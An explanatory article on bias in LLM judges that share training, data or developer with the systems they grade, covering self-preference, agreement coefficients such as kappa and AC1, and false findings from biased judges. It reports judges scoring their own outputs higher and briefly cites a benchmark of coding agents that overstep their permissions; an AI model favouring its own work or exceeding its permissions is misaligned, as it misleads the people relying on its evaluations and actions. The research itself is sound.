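# Bias in AI judges and reviewers that share the standard of the system they evaluate

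## Evaluators, standards and two kinds of error

An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that scores or compares the outputs of AI systems, or marks them as pass or fail. The system or piece of work it evaluates is the candidate. The judge and candidate are often related. The same company may have built both, or one may have been trained on text that the other generated. Human graders can be in a similar position, for instance when they mark work whose authors followed the same rules that the graders learned in training. Evaluators with a common background can make the same mistakes, so their agreement can be weak evidence that they are right.

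### What an LLM judge does

Mechanically, a judge is an ordinary language model with a grading prompt. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the process as a function of the material under evaluation and a context, usually a prompt template that sets out the criteria. The model generates a continuation of the two combined, and whoever runs the evaluation reads it as the verdict.

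An LLM judge can give its verdict as a score. The prompt sets the scale, commonly 1 to 5 or 1 to 10, and lists the qualities to weigh, such as helpfulness or accuracy. In a pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two answers to the same question or, in some setups, declares a tie. Gu and colleagues report that LLM judges come closer to human verdicts in pairwise comparisons than when they give scores. A judge can also pass or fail an answer against a rubric, a list of criteria that the judge checks one at a time.

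Public rankings of AI models already depend on such verdicts. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks language models, explains its grading in *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. For a set of simulated business projects, it uses rubric checks to assess whether the work meets the task's requirements and pairwise comparisons to assess depth of analysis and presentation. The judges for the rubric checks are Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose models are also among the candidates. Each check is assigned to one of the three judges, which grades it for every candidate. The company says it uses three judges to reduce bias toward work from the same model or model family. On HealthBench, a test of replies to health questions, it uses only one judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

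LLM judges spread because the alternatives were poor. Expert graders are slow, expensive and not always consistent. Formulas such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words a text shares with a reference text, are cheap but do badly on stories or instructions, where two good answers may share few words. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) estimates that grading a thousand items costs $1,000 or more and takes days with human graders, compared with $10 to $50 and a few hours with an LLM judge. These are rough ranges from earlier studies, but the gap is too wide for the imprecision to matter much.

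Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, tracked evaluation methods across 3,334 conference papers on text generation. LLM judges appeared in under 1 percent of the papers before 2023 and in 46 percent in 2025, while human evaluation fell from 51 to 43 percent. Only 16 percent of the 2025 papers checked the LLM judge against people. (Language models extracted these data. In a sample of 110 papers, they matched human readers about 95 percent of the time on whether a paper used an LLM judge.) *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) reports that the share of all papers with human evaluation held steady at around 20 percent while research on long-form text grew from about 30 to 50 percent of papers. Human grading has not kept up with that growth, much of which seems to have gone to LLM judges, so it is a little too strong to say that they have replaced human evaluation.

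### What it means to share a standard

A standard is the rule an evaluator uses to tell good from bad. It may be a written rubric or something a model learned in training, in which case nobody can read it directly. An evaluator and a candidate share a standard when both got it from the same source.

A language model judge can come to share a candidate's standard in several ways. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied candidates trained on text generated by another model, and identified three ways that generator could be related to the judge. The two can be the same model. One can descend from the other, either through further training or as a new model trained on the other's outputs. Or they can belong to the same family, such as different sizes or versions of GPT, with a common architecture and largely overlapping training text. The closer the relation, the more extra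 credit the judge tended to give the candidate.

Models from different companies can also share a standard. In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point to overlapping training text, similar alignment procedures (training that fits a model's behaviour to human preferences), and the widespread training of models on each other's outputs. Two developers who use the same preference data, which records which of two answers people liked better, will train the same preferences into their models. The same happens when a developer trains a model to follow written rules and then gives those rules to the judge. Since most developers do not disclose their training data, outsiders often cannot tell how closely a judge and a candidate are related.

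Human raters usually acquire a shared standard through training. Examination bodies train markers on one rubric so that a pupil's mark does not depend on who reads the essay, and this can work very well. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had eleven LLM judges mark a public collection of English essays that two trained raters had already marked. The two humans differed in average severity by about 1 percent of the score range, while the gap between the harshest and most lenient LLM judges was 15 to 33 percent. Part of that contrast comes from comparing the extremes of eleven judges with the difference between two raters, but on a matched measure of spread the judges still varied 8 to 15 times as much. The human raters plainly had the same standard, but comparing their marks with each other could not show whether it was a good standard for writing.

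### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently repeated or parallel evaluations give the same result. Validity is how well an evaluation measures what its designers want it to measure. A kitchen scale that always reads 500 grams too high is reliable, but its readings are always wrong. Both terms come from measurement in the social sciences. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a position paper, applies them to LLM judges and suggests that researchers adopted the judges before anyone had properly examined their reliability or validity.

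Error that varies from one evaluator or occasion to the next lowers reliability, and anyone who repeats the grading will notice it. Error that every evaluator makes in the same direction lowers validity but not reliability.

A judge can give consistent verdicts and still be biased. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran sixteen judges several times over the same pairs of answers. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, was the most consistent across runs, scoring 0.992 out of 1. The researchers also presented each pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose each slot half the time. Qwen's rate was 19 percentage points away from half. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers for specific claims. It marked 10.4 percent of the missing claims as present but only 0.1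 percent of the present claims as missing, so nearly all its errors were lenient. A standard reliability coefficient was 0.52 for both its verdicts and the error-free answer key, so the coefficient did not reveal these errors.

Validity also requires a verdict to change when the quality of the work changes. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven judges with edits that left the relevant quality unchanged and edits that altered it slightly. The judges scored 0.945 for holding steady under the first kind and 0.319 for responding to the second. A judge that gave every candidate the same verdict would have had a perfect score for steadiness.

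### The parts of a score

A simple model keeps the different errors apart. It treats each score that an evaluator gives a candidate as a sum of five parts:

**score = true quality + common bias + relatedness bias + judge offset + noise**

True quality is what the evaluation should measure. The other four parts are error, and they behave differently.

The judge offset is how far one evaluator's scores lie above or below the average of its pool, the set of evaluators from which an item's graders are drawn. Because offsets are measured from the pool's average, they always sum to zero across the pool. Offsets can be large. In a second collection, of Brazilian practice essays marked out of 1,000, Sunkavalli found that the harshest and most lenient of twelve LLM judges were 219 points apart on average, although all twelve correlated about equally well with human marks.

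Common bias is error in the same direction by every evaluator in the pool. If all of them mark half a point too high, the pool's average is also half a point too high, and no evaluator has an offset from it. The science-answer test used only one judge, so it cannot show how much of that judge's leniency other judges would share.

Relatedness bias is extra credit for candidates that share training, data or developer with the evaluator, so its size depends on the candidate. Its narrowest form is self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs above others of equal quality. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models grade their own and one another's outputs on simulated mental-health support, on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each of the other four models lower than the pool did, but scored its own outputs 0.41 points higher than the pool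 did. Its general strictness looks like an offset, but an offset applies to every candidate alike, so it cannot explain the higher scores for its own work. Those scores may reflect bias, or the judge may have recognised merits that the others missed, and the scores do not show which.

Noise is whatever remains, such as the variation between two runs of the same judge on the same answer.

Zhu and colleagues use a similar sum, with extra terms for the difficulty of each task and for chance variation in each generated answer. Their baseline for a candidate is its average score across the pool, and they state that this baseline includes any bias common to the whole pool. The five-part model splits the baseline into quality, common bias and relatedness bias. The split is useful for reasoning, but the pool's scores alone are not enough to calculate it, because the scores would be the same if every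 candidate's quality were half a point higher and the common bias half a point lower.

Now suppose the whole pool grades two candidates, A and B. The offsets average to zero, and with enough scores the noise nearly does too. That leaves

average for A = quality of A + common bias + relatedness bias for A

average for B = quality of B + common bias + relatedness bias for B

and, after subtraction,

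A − B = (difference in quality) + (difference in relatedness bias).

The common bias appears in both lines, so it cancels. Relatedness bias cancels only if both candidates receive the same amount of it. A judge's own offset cancels if that judge grades both candidates, which is a good reason to have the same judge apply a given rubric check to every candidate, as Artificial Analysis does.

The common bias cancels only if it is equal for both candidates, and real shared errors are not always equal. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared LLM judges with people who rated how verbose various models were. The judges' ratings followed raw length much more closely (a correlation of 0.87, against 0.44 for people). If the judges in a pool all prefer longer answers, they will raise the score of the longer of two answers, which distorts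 the comparison just as relatedness bias does, even if no judge is related to either candidate.

### A worked example

Candidate A has a true quality of 7.0 on a ten-point scale and is unrelated to the judges. Candidate B has a true quality of 6.6 but learned from the same data as all the judges. Every judge scores both candidates half a point too high and gives B a further 0.6 for its familiar style.

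| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| True quality | 7.0 | 6.6 |
| Common bias | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Relatedness bias | 0 | +0.6 |
| Pool average | 7.5 | 7.7 |

B wins by 0.2, although A is better by 0.4. Suppose three judges have small offsets of −0.05, 0 and +0.05. Ignoring noise, they give A 7.45, 7.50 and 7.55, and B 7.65, 7.70 and 7.75. All three prefer B, and even B's lowest mark is above A's highest, so the pool would get an excellent score on any ordinary test of reliability.

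Subtracting half a point from every score to correct the common bias would not help here, because B would still win, 7.2 to 7.0. The ranking depends on whether the relatedness bias exceeds the quality gap of 0.4. Common bias causes errors when there is a fixed pass mark. With a pass mark of 7.0, an unrelated candidate of quality 6.6 would score 7.1 and pass when it should fail.

Averaging more scores makes the wrong ranking more likely, because it reduces the noise but not the bias. Sunkavalli writes of repeated calls to a single essay judge that "replication sharpens a biased number." Suppose the noise on each score is independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If one judge scores each candidate once, B comes out ahead about 61 percent of the time. With an average of 100 scores for each, that rises to 99.8 percent.

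There are three main views of what to do when an evaluator shares the candidate's standard. The first is that sharing it is proper, because an evaluator ought to apply the rule the candidate was supposed to follow. The second is that evaluation should use a varied pool of judges, from different developers and with different training histories. The third is that only outside evidence is adequate, meaning labels or outcomes produced without the evaluator, the candidate or the training they share.

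## How agreement between evaluators is measured

Researchers check an LLM judge by comparing its verdicts with its own verdicts from another run, with those of other evaluators, or with human labels. All three comparisons are called agreement, but a judge can be very consistent across runs and still match human labels badly. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. Llama gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3 percent of the answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3 percent. Their correlations with the average score of nine human raters were only 0.275 for Llama and 0.340 for Qwen, where 1 is a perfect correlation. On average, Llama also scored the answers 23 points higher than the human raters did, and Qwen scored them 9.5 points higher.

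### With itself, with other judges, with people

A judge's agreement with itself across repeated runs, called test-retest agreement, depends heavily on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Norman and colleagues set the temperature to zero and found test-retest scores between 0.888 and 0.992 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions for which people have compared different chatbots' answers. (On the coefficient they used, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.) *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) left the randomness on and ran three open models three times each on the same benchmark. The models scored 0.265, 0.507 and 0.563, and even the most consistent one gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3 percent of the items. The two studies used different models, so temperature may not fully explain the difference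 in scores.

Switching the randomness off does not make a judge more accurate. In a second test, Haldar and Hockenmaier had three models judge whether summaries were factually consistent with their source articles. The best model had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on consistent and on inconsistent summaries) of 79.2 percent without randomness, 79.4 percent in a typical single run with it, and 80.6 percent by majority vote over three such runs. The differences are small, but all three models showed the same order. A judge with its randomness off gives the same answer to a borderline case every time, which hides its uncertainty.

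Different judges usually agree with each other less than each agrees with itself. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) used two judges to score how misaligned a model's answers were. Claude Haiku 4.5's agreement with itself over three runs was 0.977, but its agreement with the other judge was 0.627. Random variation in Haiku's scores can explain very little of that difference.

Some disagreement between judges comes only from a difference in strictness, called the judge offset. One way to check for this is to compare a coefficient that falls when one judge is stricter with a rank correlation, which depends only on how each judge orders the answers. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for language models in the German public sector, made this comparison on 200 samples. The first coefficient varied widely by criterion. It was 0.68 for factual correctness on question answering, 0.55 for factual correctness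 on summaries, and 0.42 for noise sensitivity. The rank correlations were nearly identical, so the judges disagreed about which answers were better, and correcting for strictness would not have helped much.

When two judges disagree, at least one is wrong. Agreement is harder to interpret because it can come from a shared standard. In that case, the panel provides only as much information as a smaller number of independent evaluators would. That smaller number is called the effective number of votes.

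Comparing a judge's labels with human labels comes closest to testing validity, but people disagree too, so researchers often treat the agreement among people as the target. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) had five experts label the same items and compared the judge's agreement with the experts to the range of agreement across the ten pairs of experts. This is sensible, but agreement among people only measures reliability. In SummEval, a collection of rated summaries that Haldar and Hockenmaier also used, agreement among the expert raters was 0.413 in a first round and 0.713 in a second. The experts could have become more accurate or just converged.

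### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two evaluators give the same label. It is easy to understand, but it includes agreement that happens by chance. If two judges each tossed a coin to pass or fail every answer, they would agree about half the time.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts the luck:

**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

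Chance agreement is how often two evaluators would match if each assigned labels at random while keeping its own overall label frequencies. For example, if two judges mark the same 100 answers as pass or fail, each would keep its number of passes and fails but assign them to the answers at random.

| | Judge 2 passes | Judge 2 fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge 1 passes** | 45 | 5 | 50 |
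| **Judge 1 fails** | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The two judges agree on 45 + 45 = 90 of the 100 answers, so observed agreement is 0.90. Each judge passes half the answers. By chance, both would pass an answer 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the time and both would fail it 0.25 of the time, so chance agreement is 0.50. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80, which means the judges achieved 80 percent of the possible agreement beyond chance.

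Many papers translate kappa into words with a scale that J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977: 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch had no evidence for the cut-offs, and the same kappa can mean quite different things on different data.

### When nearly every answer gets the same label

Now suppose most of the answers are good. The judges still differ on 10 out of 100, five in each direction, but they both pass far more of the other 90.

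| | Each judge passes 50% | Each judge passes 90% | Each judge passes 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 45 | 85 | 90 |
| Both fail | 45 | 5 | 0 |
| Judges differ | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement in kappa | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.905 |
| **Cohen's kappa** | **0.80** | **0.44** | **−0.05** |
| **Gwet's AC1** | **0.80** | **0.88** | **0.89** |

Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce, so it can be low even when percent agreement is high. If two judges agree on 90 percent of answers and each passes half of them, kappa is 0.80. If each passes 95 percent, they would agree 90.5 percent of the time by chance, so the same 90 percent agreement gives a kappa just below zero. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox.

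Kilem Gwet's AC1 is the usual alternative to kappa. It uses the same formula but estimates chance agreement differently. For two labels, the estimate is 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of "pass" verdicts averaged over the two evaluators. This is 0.50 when the labels are evenly split and falls toward zero as they become lopsided, because Gwet treats lopsided labels as a sign that the evaluators were seldom guessing.

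The choice of measure matters because lopsided labels are common. Mohtadi and Demartini (2026), in *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis*, studied judges that decide whether a document is relevant to a search query. Only 27 and 15 percent of the documents in their two collections were relevant. They sorted similar items into groups, and in the most lopsided groups kappa fell toward zero while AC1 did not. They made AC1 their main measure. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves out kappa because its validation sets are deliberately lopsided. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which tested judges on replies to users showing signs of psychosis, also expected lopsided labels but chose kappa for that reason. Its three judges had kappas of 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56 with the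 human consensus.

Both choices are defensible because the two coefficients measure different things. In the last column of the table, the judges' verdicts nearly always match, which AC1 reflects, but the judges did not agree on a single failed answer. Kappa reflects the lack of any sign that they can recognise the same failures, which matters more if the evaluation is meant to catch rare failures.

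In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that overstep their permissions, Gemini 3 Flash served as a judge and had a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on one type of violation and 0.37 on another. On two rare types, its kappas were −0.01 and −0.02. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* attributes the low values mainly to the kappa paradox, since the judge and the annotators agreed on nearly all items. This explanation is arithmetically correct, but it does not show that the judge can detect those two rare violations. Testing that would require more examples of them.

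*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports percent agreement alongside two chance-corrected coefficients, so readers can tell real disagreement from an effect of most labels falling in one category. When two evaluators give pass-or-fail verdicts, reporting the number of pass-pass, pass-fail, fail-pass and fail-fail pairs would make this distinction even clearer.

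### More evaluators and other kinds of score

Cohen's kappa handles two evaluators and labels without an order. Other designs need other coefficients.

| Coefficient | How it works | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Share of items with matching labels | As a plain first figure, beside a chance-corrected one |
| Cohen's kappa | Corrects for chance using each evaluator's own label frequencies | Two evaluators, unordered labels |
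| Weighted kappa | Counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones | Two evaluators, ordered scores such as 1 to 5 |
| Fleiss' kappa | Averages agreement over all pairs of evaluators and corrects for chance using pooled label frequencies | Three or more evaluators, the same number for each item |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance) | Any number of evaluators, missing verdicts, any type of scale |
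| Gwet's AC1 | Corrects for chance with an estimate that shrinks when labels are lopsided | Labels of which one is rare |
| Intraclass correlation (ICC) | Share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items | Numerical scores |

Krippendorff's alpha is the most flexible agreement measure because researchers can choose how to define the distance between labels. With pass/fail labels, all disagreements count the same, while on a 1-to-5 scale, a three-point gap counts more than a one-point gap. Researchers conventionally treat an alpha above 0.67 as acceptable and above 0.80 as good.

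The intraclass correlation has several versions, and the differences matter when judges are biased. The absolute-agreement version goes down if one evaluator is stricter than another. The consistency version does not, so two judges whose scores always differ by exactly two points would get a perfect 1. The coefficient can also describe either a single evaluator or the average of a panel. Tiwari reports 0.996 for the average of the nine human raters, whose scores correlated with one another at 0.967. The panel figure is higher because averaging reduces noise, though it does not remove errors the raters share.

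None of these coefficients directly measures whether a judge ranks candidates correctly. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had thirteen judges mark nine models' answers to trivia questions against reference answers. They measured agreement with Scott's pi, which is similar to kappa but estimates chance agreement from the average of the two evaluators' label frequencies. Some judges agreed with people on more than 90 percent of answers but still gave a model a total score more than 10 points away from the human one. Mistral 7B had a pi of only 0.66 but ranked the nine models in almost the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.98. A simple program that checked whether the response contained the reference answer had a pi of 0.64 and a rank correlation of 0.99. Both made similar errors for every model, so the errors largely cancelled in the ranking,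 as would a bias that affected all models equally.

### The 2023 claim about GPT-4

Much of the early confidence in LLM judges came from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). The researchers collected six chatbots' answers to the MT-Bench questions, along with about 3,000 votes on pairs of those answers from 58 people, mostly graduate students. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, judged the same pairs. On the first turn of the conversations, GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 85 percent of the time, while two human voters agreed with each other 81 percent of the time. The researchers concluded that LLM judges could match human preferences as well as people match one another.

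These figures leave out ties. GPT-4 and the voters could each call a tie, and the researchers also counted a tie when swapping the order of the answers changed GPT-4's verdict. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66 percent of the time, and people agreed with each other 63 percent of the time. Leaving out ties reduced the comparisons between GPT-4 and people from 1,343 to 859, and the excluded ones were presumably the closer calls.

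The comparison between GPT-4 and people holds with or without a correction for chance, but the correction makes the absolute level of agreement less impressive. Zheng and colleagues give chance agreement as 50 percent without ties and 33 percent with them. GPT-4's 85 percent agreement without ties therefore becomes a kappa of 0.70, and its 66 percent with ties becomes 0.49. Agreement among people, with ties included, becomes about 0.45.

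Agreement also depended on how closely matched the chatbots were, rising from about 70 percent for near equals to nearly 100 percent when one was much better than the other. The same judge will therefore show higher agreement on a benchmark with many mismatched pairs than on one made up of near equals, which are what developers usually want to compare.

### Twenty-one judges and a gap that chance does not explain

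In June 2026, Norman and colleagues evaluated 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks, using about 541,000 judgments. They compared each judge's kappa with its exact match, the share of items on which its verdict equals the human label. On MT-Bench, exact match was 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points higher than kappa for every judge. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an exact match of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511.

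Their explanation is that exact match gives credit for lucky agreement. They put chance agreement on MT-Bench at about one third, because the labels (first answer better, second answer better, tie) are fairly balanced. But with those numbers

kappa = (0.849 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.77,

which is a long way from 0.511. Luck accounts for about 8 of the 34 points. To get from 0.849 to 0.511 by chance correction alone, chance agreement would have to be 0.69, and that would require very lopsided labels. Norman and colleagues also write that balanced labels raise chance agreement. They lower it, as the pass-or-fail table above shows.

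Ties may better explain the rest of the gap. Exact match in this study leaves out every item that people called a tie, but the definition of kappa does not exclude these items, so the two figures may describe different sets of data. A judge that matched the human label on 67 percent of all items, ties included, would have a kappa of 0.51 if chance agreement were one third. That 67 percent is close to the 66 percent agreement that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 with ties included. This explanation is an inference, because Norman and colleagues do not report agreement with ties included.

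On RewardBench, where people called no ties, chance correction explains nearly all of the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro's exact match of 0.956 and its reported kappa of 0.898. Each item has one chosen and one rejected answer, and the researchers randomised their order, so chance agreement should be about one half. Correcting for that would give a kappa of 0.91.

Reporting a chance-corrected figure is still good advice, but the size of the gap on MT-Bench does not measure how much of the judges' agreement was luck. A kappa near 0.5 on that benchmark also does not show that a judge is mediocre, since people reach only about 0.45 with each other on the rough calculation above. MT-Bench may be too noisy to tell good judges apart. OpenAI's GPT-4o and the much newer GPT-5.4 have almost the same kappa on it, 0.451 and 0.457, but they score 0.309 and 0.606 on JudgeBench, whose labels record which answer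 is objectively correct. Agreement with what people prefer is also weak evidence that a judge can tell what is correct. Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench.

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge (0.992) but strongly preferred answers in one position (a position bias of 0.192). It also did badly on JudgeBench, where its kappa was 0.289, the third lowest, and it changed its verdict on 36.7 percent of pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the second most repeatable judge on MT-Bench, had the second largest position bias, 0.125.

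### High agreement and false findings

A judge can agree closely with people and still favour one candidate. Suppose two candidates each give 100 answers, and people pass 50 from each. Two judges mark the same answers, and each agrees with the people on 90 of the 100 answers from each candidate.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| People pass | 50 | 50 |
| Judge 1 passes | 50 | 50 |
| Judge 2 passes | 40 | 60 |

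For each candidate, Judge 1 passes five bad answers and fails five good ones. Judge 2 fails ten of A's good answers and passes ten of B's bad ones. Over all 200 answers, both judges agree with the people 90 percent of the time and have a kappa of 0.80. Every coefficient in the list above is the same for the two judges, because it depends on the number and kind of mismatches, not on which candidate they involve. Yet Judge 2 scores B 20 points above A, although the two are equally good. A researcher would probably publish this result, since a standard significance test would put the probability of so large a gap arising by luck at about 1 in 200.

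*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) introduces evalstats, a software package for analysing AI evaluations, and measures how often biased judges lead to false findings of a difference between candidates. Arawjo simulated comparisons between candidates of equal true quality, gave the judges various biases, such as a preference for longer answers, and ran ordinary significance tests on their scores. At the usual threshold, a sound test should report a false difference 5 percent of the time.

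On rating scales such as 1 to 5, the false-positive rate was highest when weighted kappa or the intraclass correlation between judge and people was between 0.80 and 0.90. It returned to 5 percent only when agreement was above 0.99. Percent agreement and AC1 were no safer to rely on for these scales. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the false-positive rate fell as kappa rose, but it was still about 37 percent at a kappa of 0.81.

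Better agreement can lead to more false findings, likely because a significance test compares the difference between two averages with the noise in the scores. A judge that agrees poorly with people is often noisy, and the noise hides its bias. As the noise falls, agreement improves and the same bias begins to produce "significant" results. Agreement has to be almost perfect before it rules out bias. The exact percentages depend on the biases Arawjo chose to simulate, so they are not estimates of how many published findings are false.

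In one of Arawjo's demonstrations, six judges from six providers scored 860 real essays by students learning English, on four topics, and Arawjo averaged their scores. On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, agreement with trained human raters was "substantial" (weighted kappa = 0.66). The judges' scores showed a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.00019), but human raters' scores for all 860 essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). Even with six providers, the judges overrated essays about being busy by 0.15 points and slightly underrated those about distance learning.

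The corrected tests in evalstats use prediction-powered inference, which estimates the judge's errors from a small random sample of human labels and adjusts the comparison for them. With the correction, the difference between topics was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.31). Across 300 random selections of essays for people to label, the corrected test found a difference between topics 5.0 percent of the time, which is the intended rate.

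The correction can also reveal a real difference that the judge's bias obscures. In a second demonstration, with synthetic data, the new version of a feedback tool was truly 1.5 points better on a 25-point scale, but its answers were shorter and the judge gave longer answers higher scores. The judge rated the new version 0.08 points lower than the old one, even though the judge's scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.83 with human labels. The corrected estimate put the new version 1.43 points higher.

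High agreement is still useful because it lets a judge save more human labelling once a correction is in place. In Arawjo's simulations, a judge with a kappa of about 0.6 made a set of human labels as informative as a set roughly one and a half times as large. A judge with a kappa below about 0.4 added almost nothing. With three candidates, the corrected tests detected real differences about 9 percentage points more often, on average, than tests on the human labels alone.

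## The case for evaluators that share the standard

For some questions, an evaluator has to share the candidate's standard. Suppose a company tells its chatbot to keep refusals to one sentence and wants to know whether it does. The evaluator must apply the one-sentence rule, even if a longer refusal would be kinder. An evaluator that grades kindness instead may grade it correctly, but the company still won't know whether the chatbot followed the rule.

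*Reflect* (2026), which tests a method for getting models to follow a written list of principles, takes this approach openly. GPT-4.1 scored each response on each principle, from 1 (complete violation) to 5 (complete conformity). The researchers note that these scores measure conformity to the given principles rather than general human preference.

If conformity is the aim, much of the disagreement between evaluators is worth removing. Suppose an exam board decides that spelling counts for a tenth of an essay's mark, but one marker privately counts it for half. The gap between that marker's scores and the others' comes from the marker's private rule rather than the essay. Adding more markers with private rules would make the average reflect their preferences as well as the board's rule.

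The argument is most convincing when the rules are concrete. *SEQUOR* (2026) tests whether models keep to explicit constraints over a conversation. To check its judges, it paired 500 constraints with 500 tasks and had two models write one answer that satisfied each constraint and one that broke it. The paper concludes that models can judge such constraints reliably, although all four judges tested were better at detecting violations than at confirming compliance. Some of the apparent mistakes on answers meant to comply may have been correct verdicts, since a model that tries to satisfy a constraint can fail.

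### What training does to human raters

Organisations that rate people's work have long tried to give their raters a common standard. The best-studied method is frame-of-reference training, which Bernardin and Buckley proposed in 1981 for ratings of job performance. *Beyond rating accuracy* (Gorman, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) describes a 45-minute version. The trainer reads out the definition of each quality and describes what good and bad performance look like. The trainees rate a practice video, compare their ratings on a whiteboard, and then learn the target scores and the reasons for them.

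Gorman and colleagues pooled four studies in which 471 students rated two videos of managers, one weak and one strong, in a meeting with a subordinate. The difference between the two performances explained 54.6 percent of the variation in ratings among the 302 students with frame-of-reference training, and 33.5 percent among the 169 who had watched only a general video about assessment. Training also reduced the share of variation due to raters disagreeing about the size of that difference, from 22.8 to 13.0 percent. These results match what the argument for a shared standard implies, but the test was easy because the researchers chose the two videos for their clear examples of good and bad behaviour.

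Training appears to improve accuracy as well as agreement. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) combined more than four times as many studies as an earlier review and found that frame-of-reference training made ratings more accurate, though some measures of accuracy improved more than others.

But accuracy in this research means closeness to "true scores" set by experts. For the two videos, the experts were three graduate students with assessor training, who rated each manager separately, then met to agree on final scores. On a five-point scale, the trained group's average ratings of the weak manager were about 0.21 points from the experts' scores, compared with 0.30 for the untrained group. For the strong manager, the trained group was no closer. If the experts had made a mistake, successful training would have passed it on to the raters, and their measured accuracy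 would still have gone up. Gorman and colleagues report that researchers have criticised true scores because experts often disagree and studies define the scores differently.

Markers have found it harder to agree on essays than on videos. Norway abandoned a national writing test in 2006, a year after launching it, because markers disagreed too much. It later built a new test around a panel of teachers who would train together for years. In *Teachers as Raters* (Skar and Jølle, 2017), eight of these teachers, who had been on the panel for two to five years, marked the same 50 texts on six scales. Two teachers gave the same mark only 44.7 percent of the time, and the harshest and most lenient were nearly half a point apart on a five-level scale.

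The intraclass correlation for a single teacher was 0.61, up from 0.46 for a different group of panel members in 2010. The real improvement was probably smaller, because differences in strictness counted as disagreement only in the 2010 coefficient.

*Using FACETS to model rater training effects* (Cushing Weigle, 1998) found a similar pattern among sixteen raters of English placement essays at the University of California, Los Angeles. After training, most raters were more consistent with themselves, but they still differed significantly in severity. Eckes cites research in which such differences persisted for three years. The two essay raters in Sunkavalli's study therefore matched more closely than trained raters typically do.

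Skar and Jølle's interviews suggest one reason. One teacher sometimes did not follow the official example texts because he found their marks too lenient. Another marked the examples before looking at the official marks and sometimes differed from them by two levels. An exam board could treat these disagreements as a failure of training, but they could also mean that experienced teachers saw something in the texts that the official standard missed. In that case, training the teachers to agree would have lost information.

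Some researchers have worried that training for agreement makes marking shallower. *Assessment criteria in a large-scale writing test* recounts a dispute in which Charney argued that raters have to read quickly and superficially to be reliable, while Huot found evidence that they do not. Haswell and Elliot (2019) describe an older alternative to intensive training in *Holistic Scoring of Written Discourse To 1985*. In a 1940 examination in Devon, four teachers read each essay quickly and independently, and the examiners averaged their marks. The Norwegian results show the appeal of averaging, since the average of all eight teachers' marks had a reliability of 0.93.

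### Judging a model by its developer's own rules

Some AI developers publish a specification, a document that describes how their models should behave. Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argue in *SpecEval* that a model should at least satisfy its developer's specification when the developer's own model is the judge. They call this three-way consistency because it compares the specification, the model's answers and the judge's verdicts on those answers.

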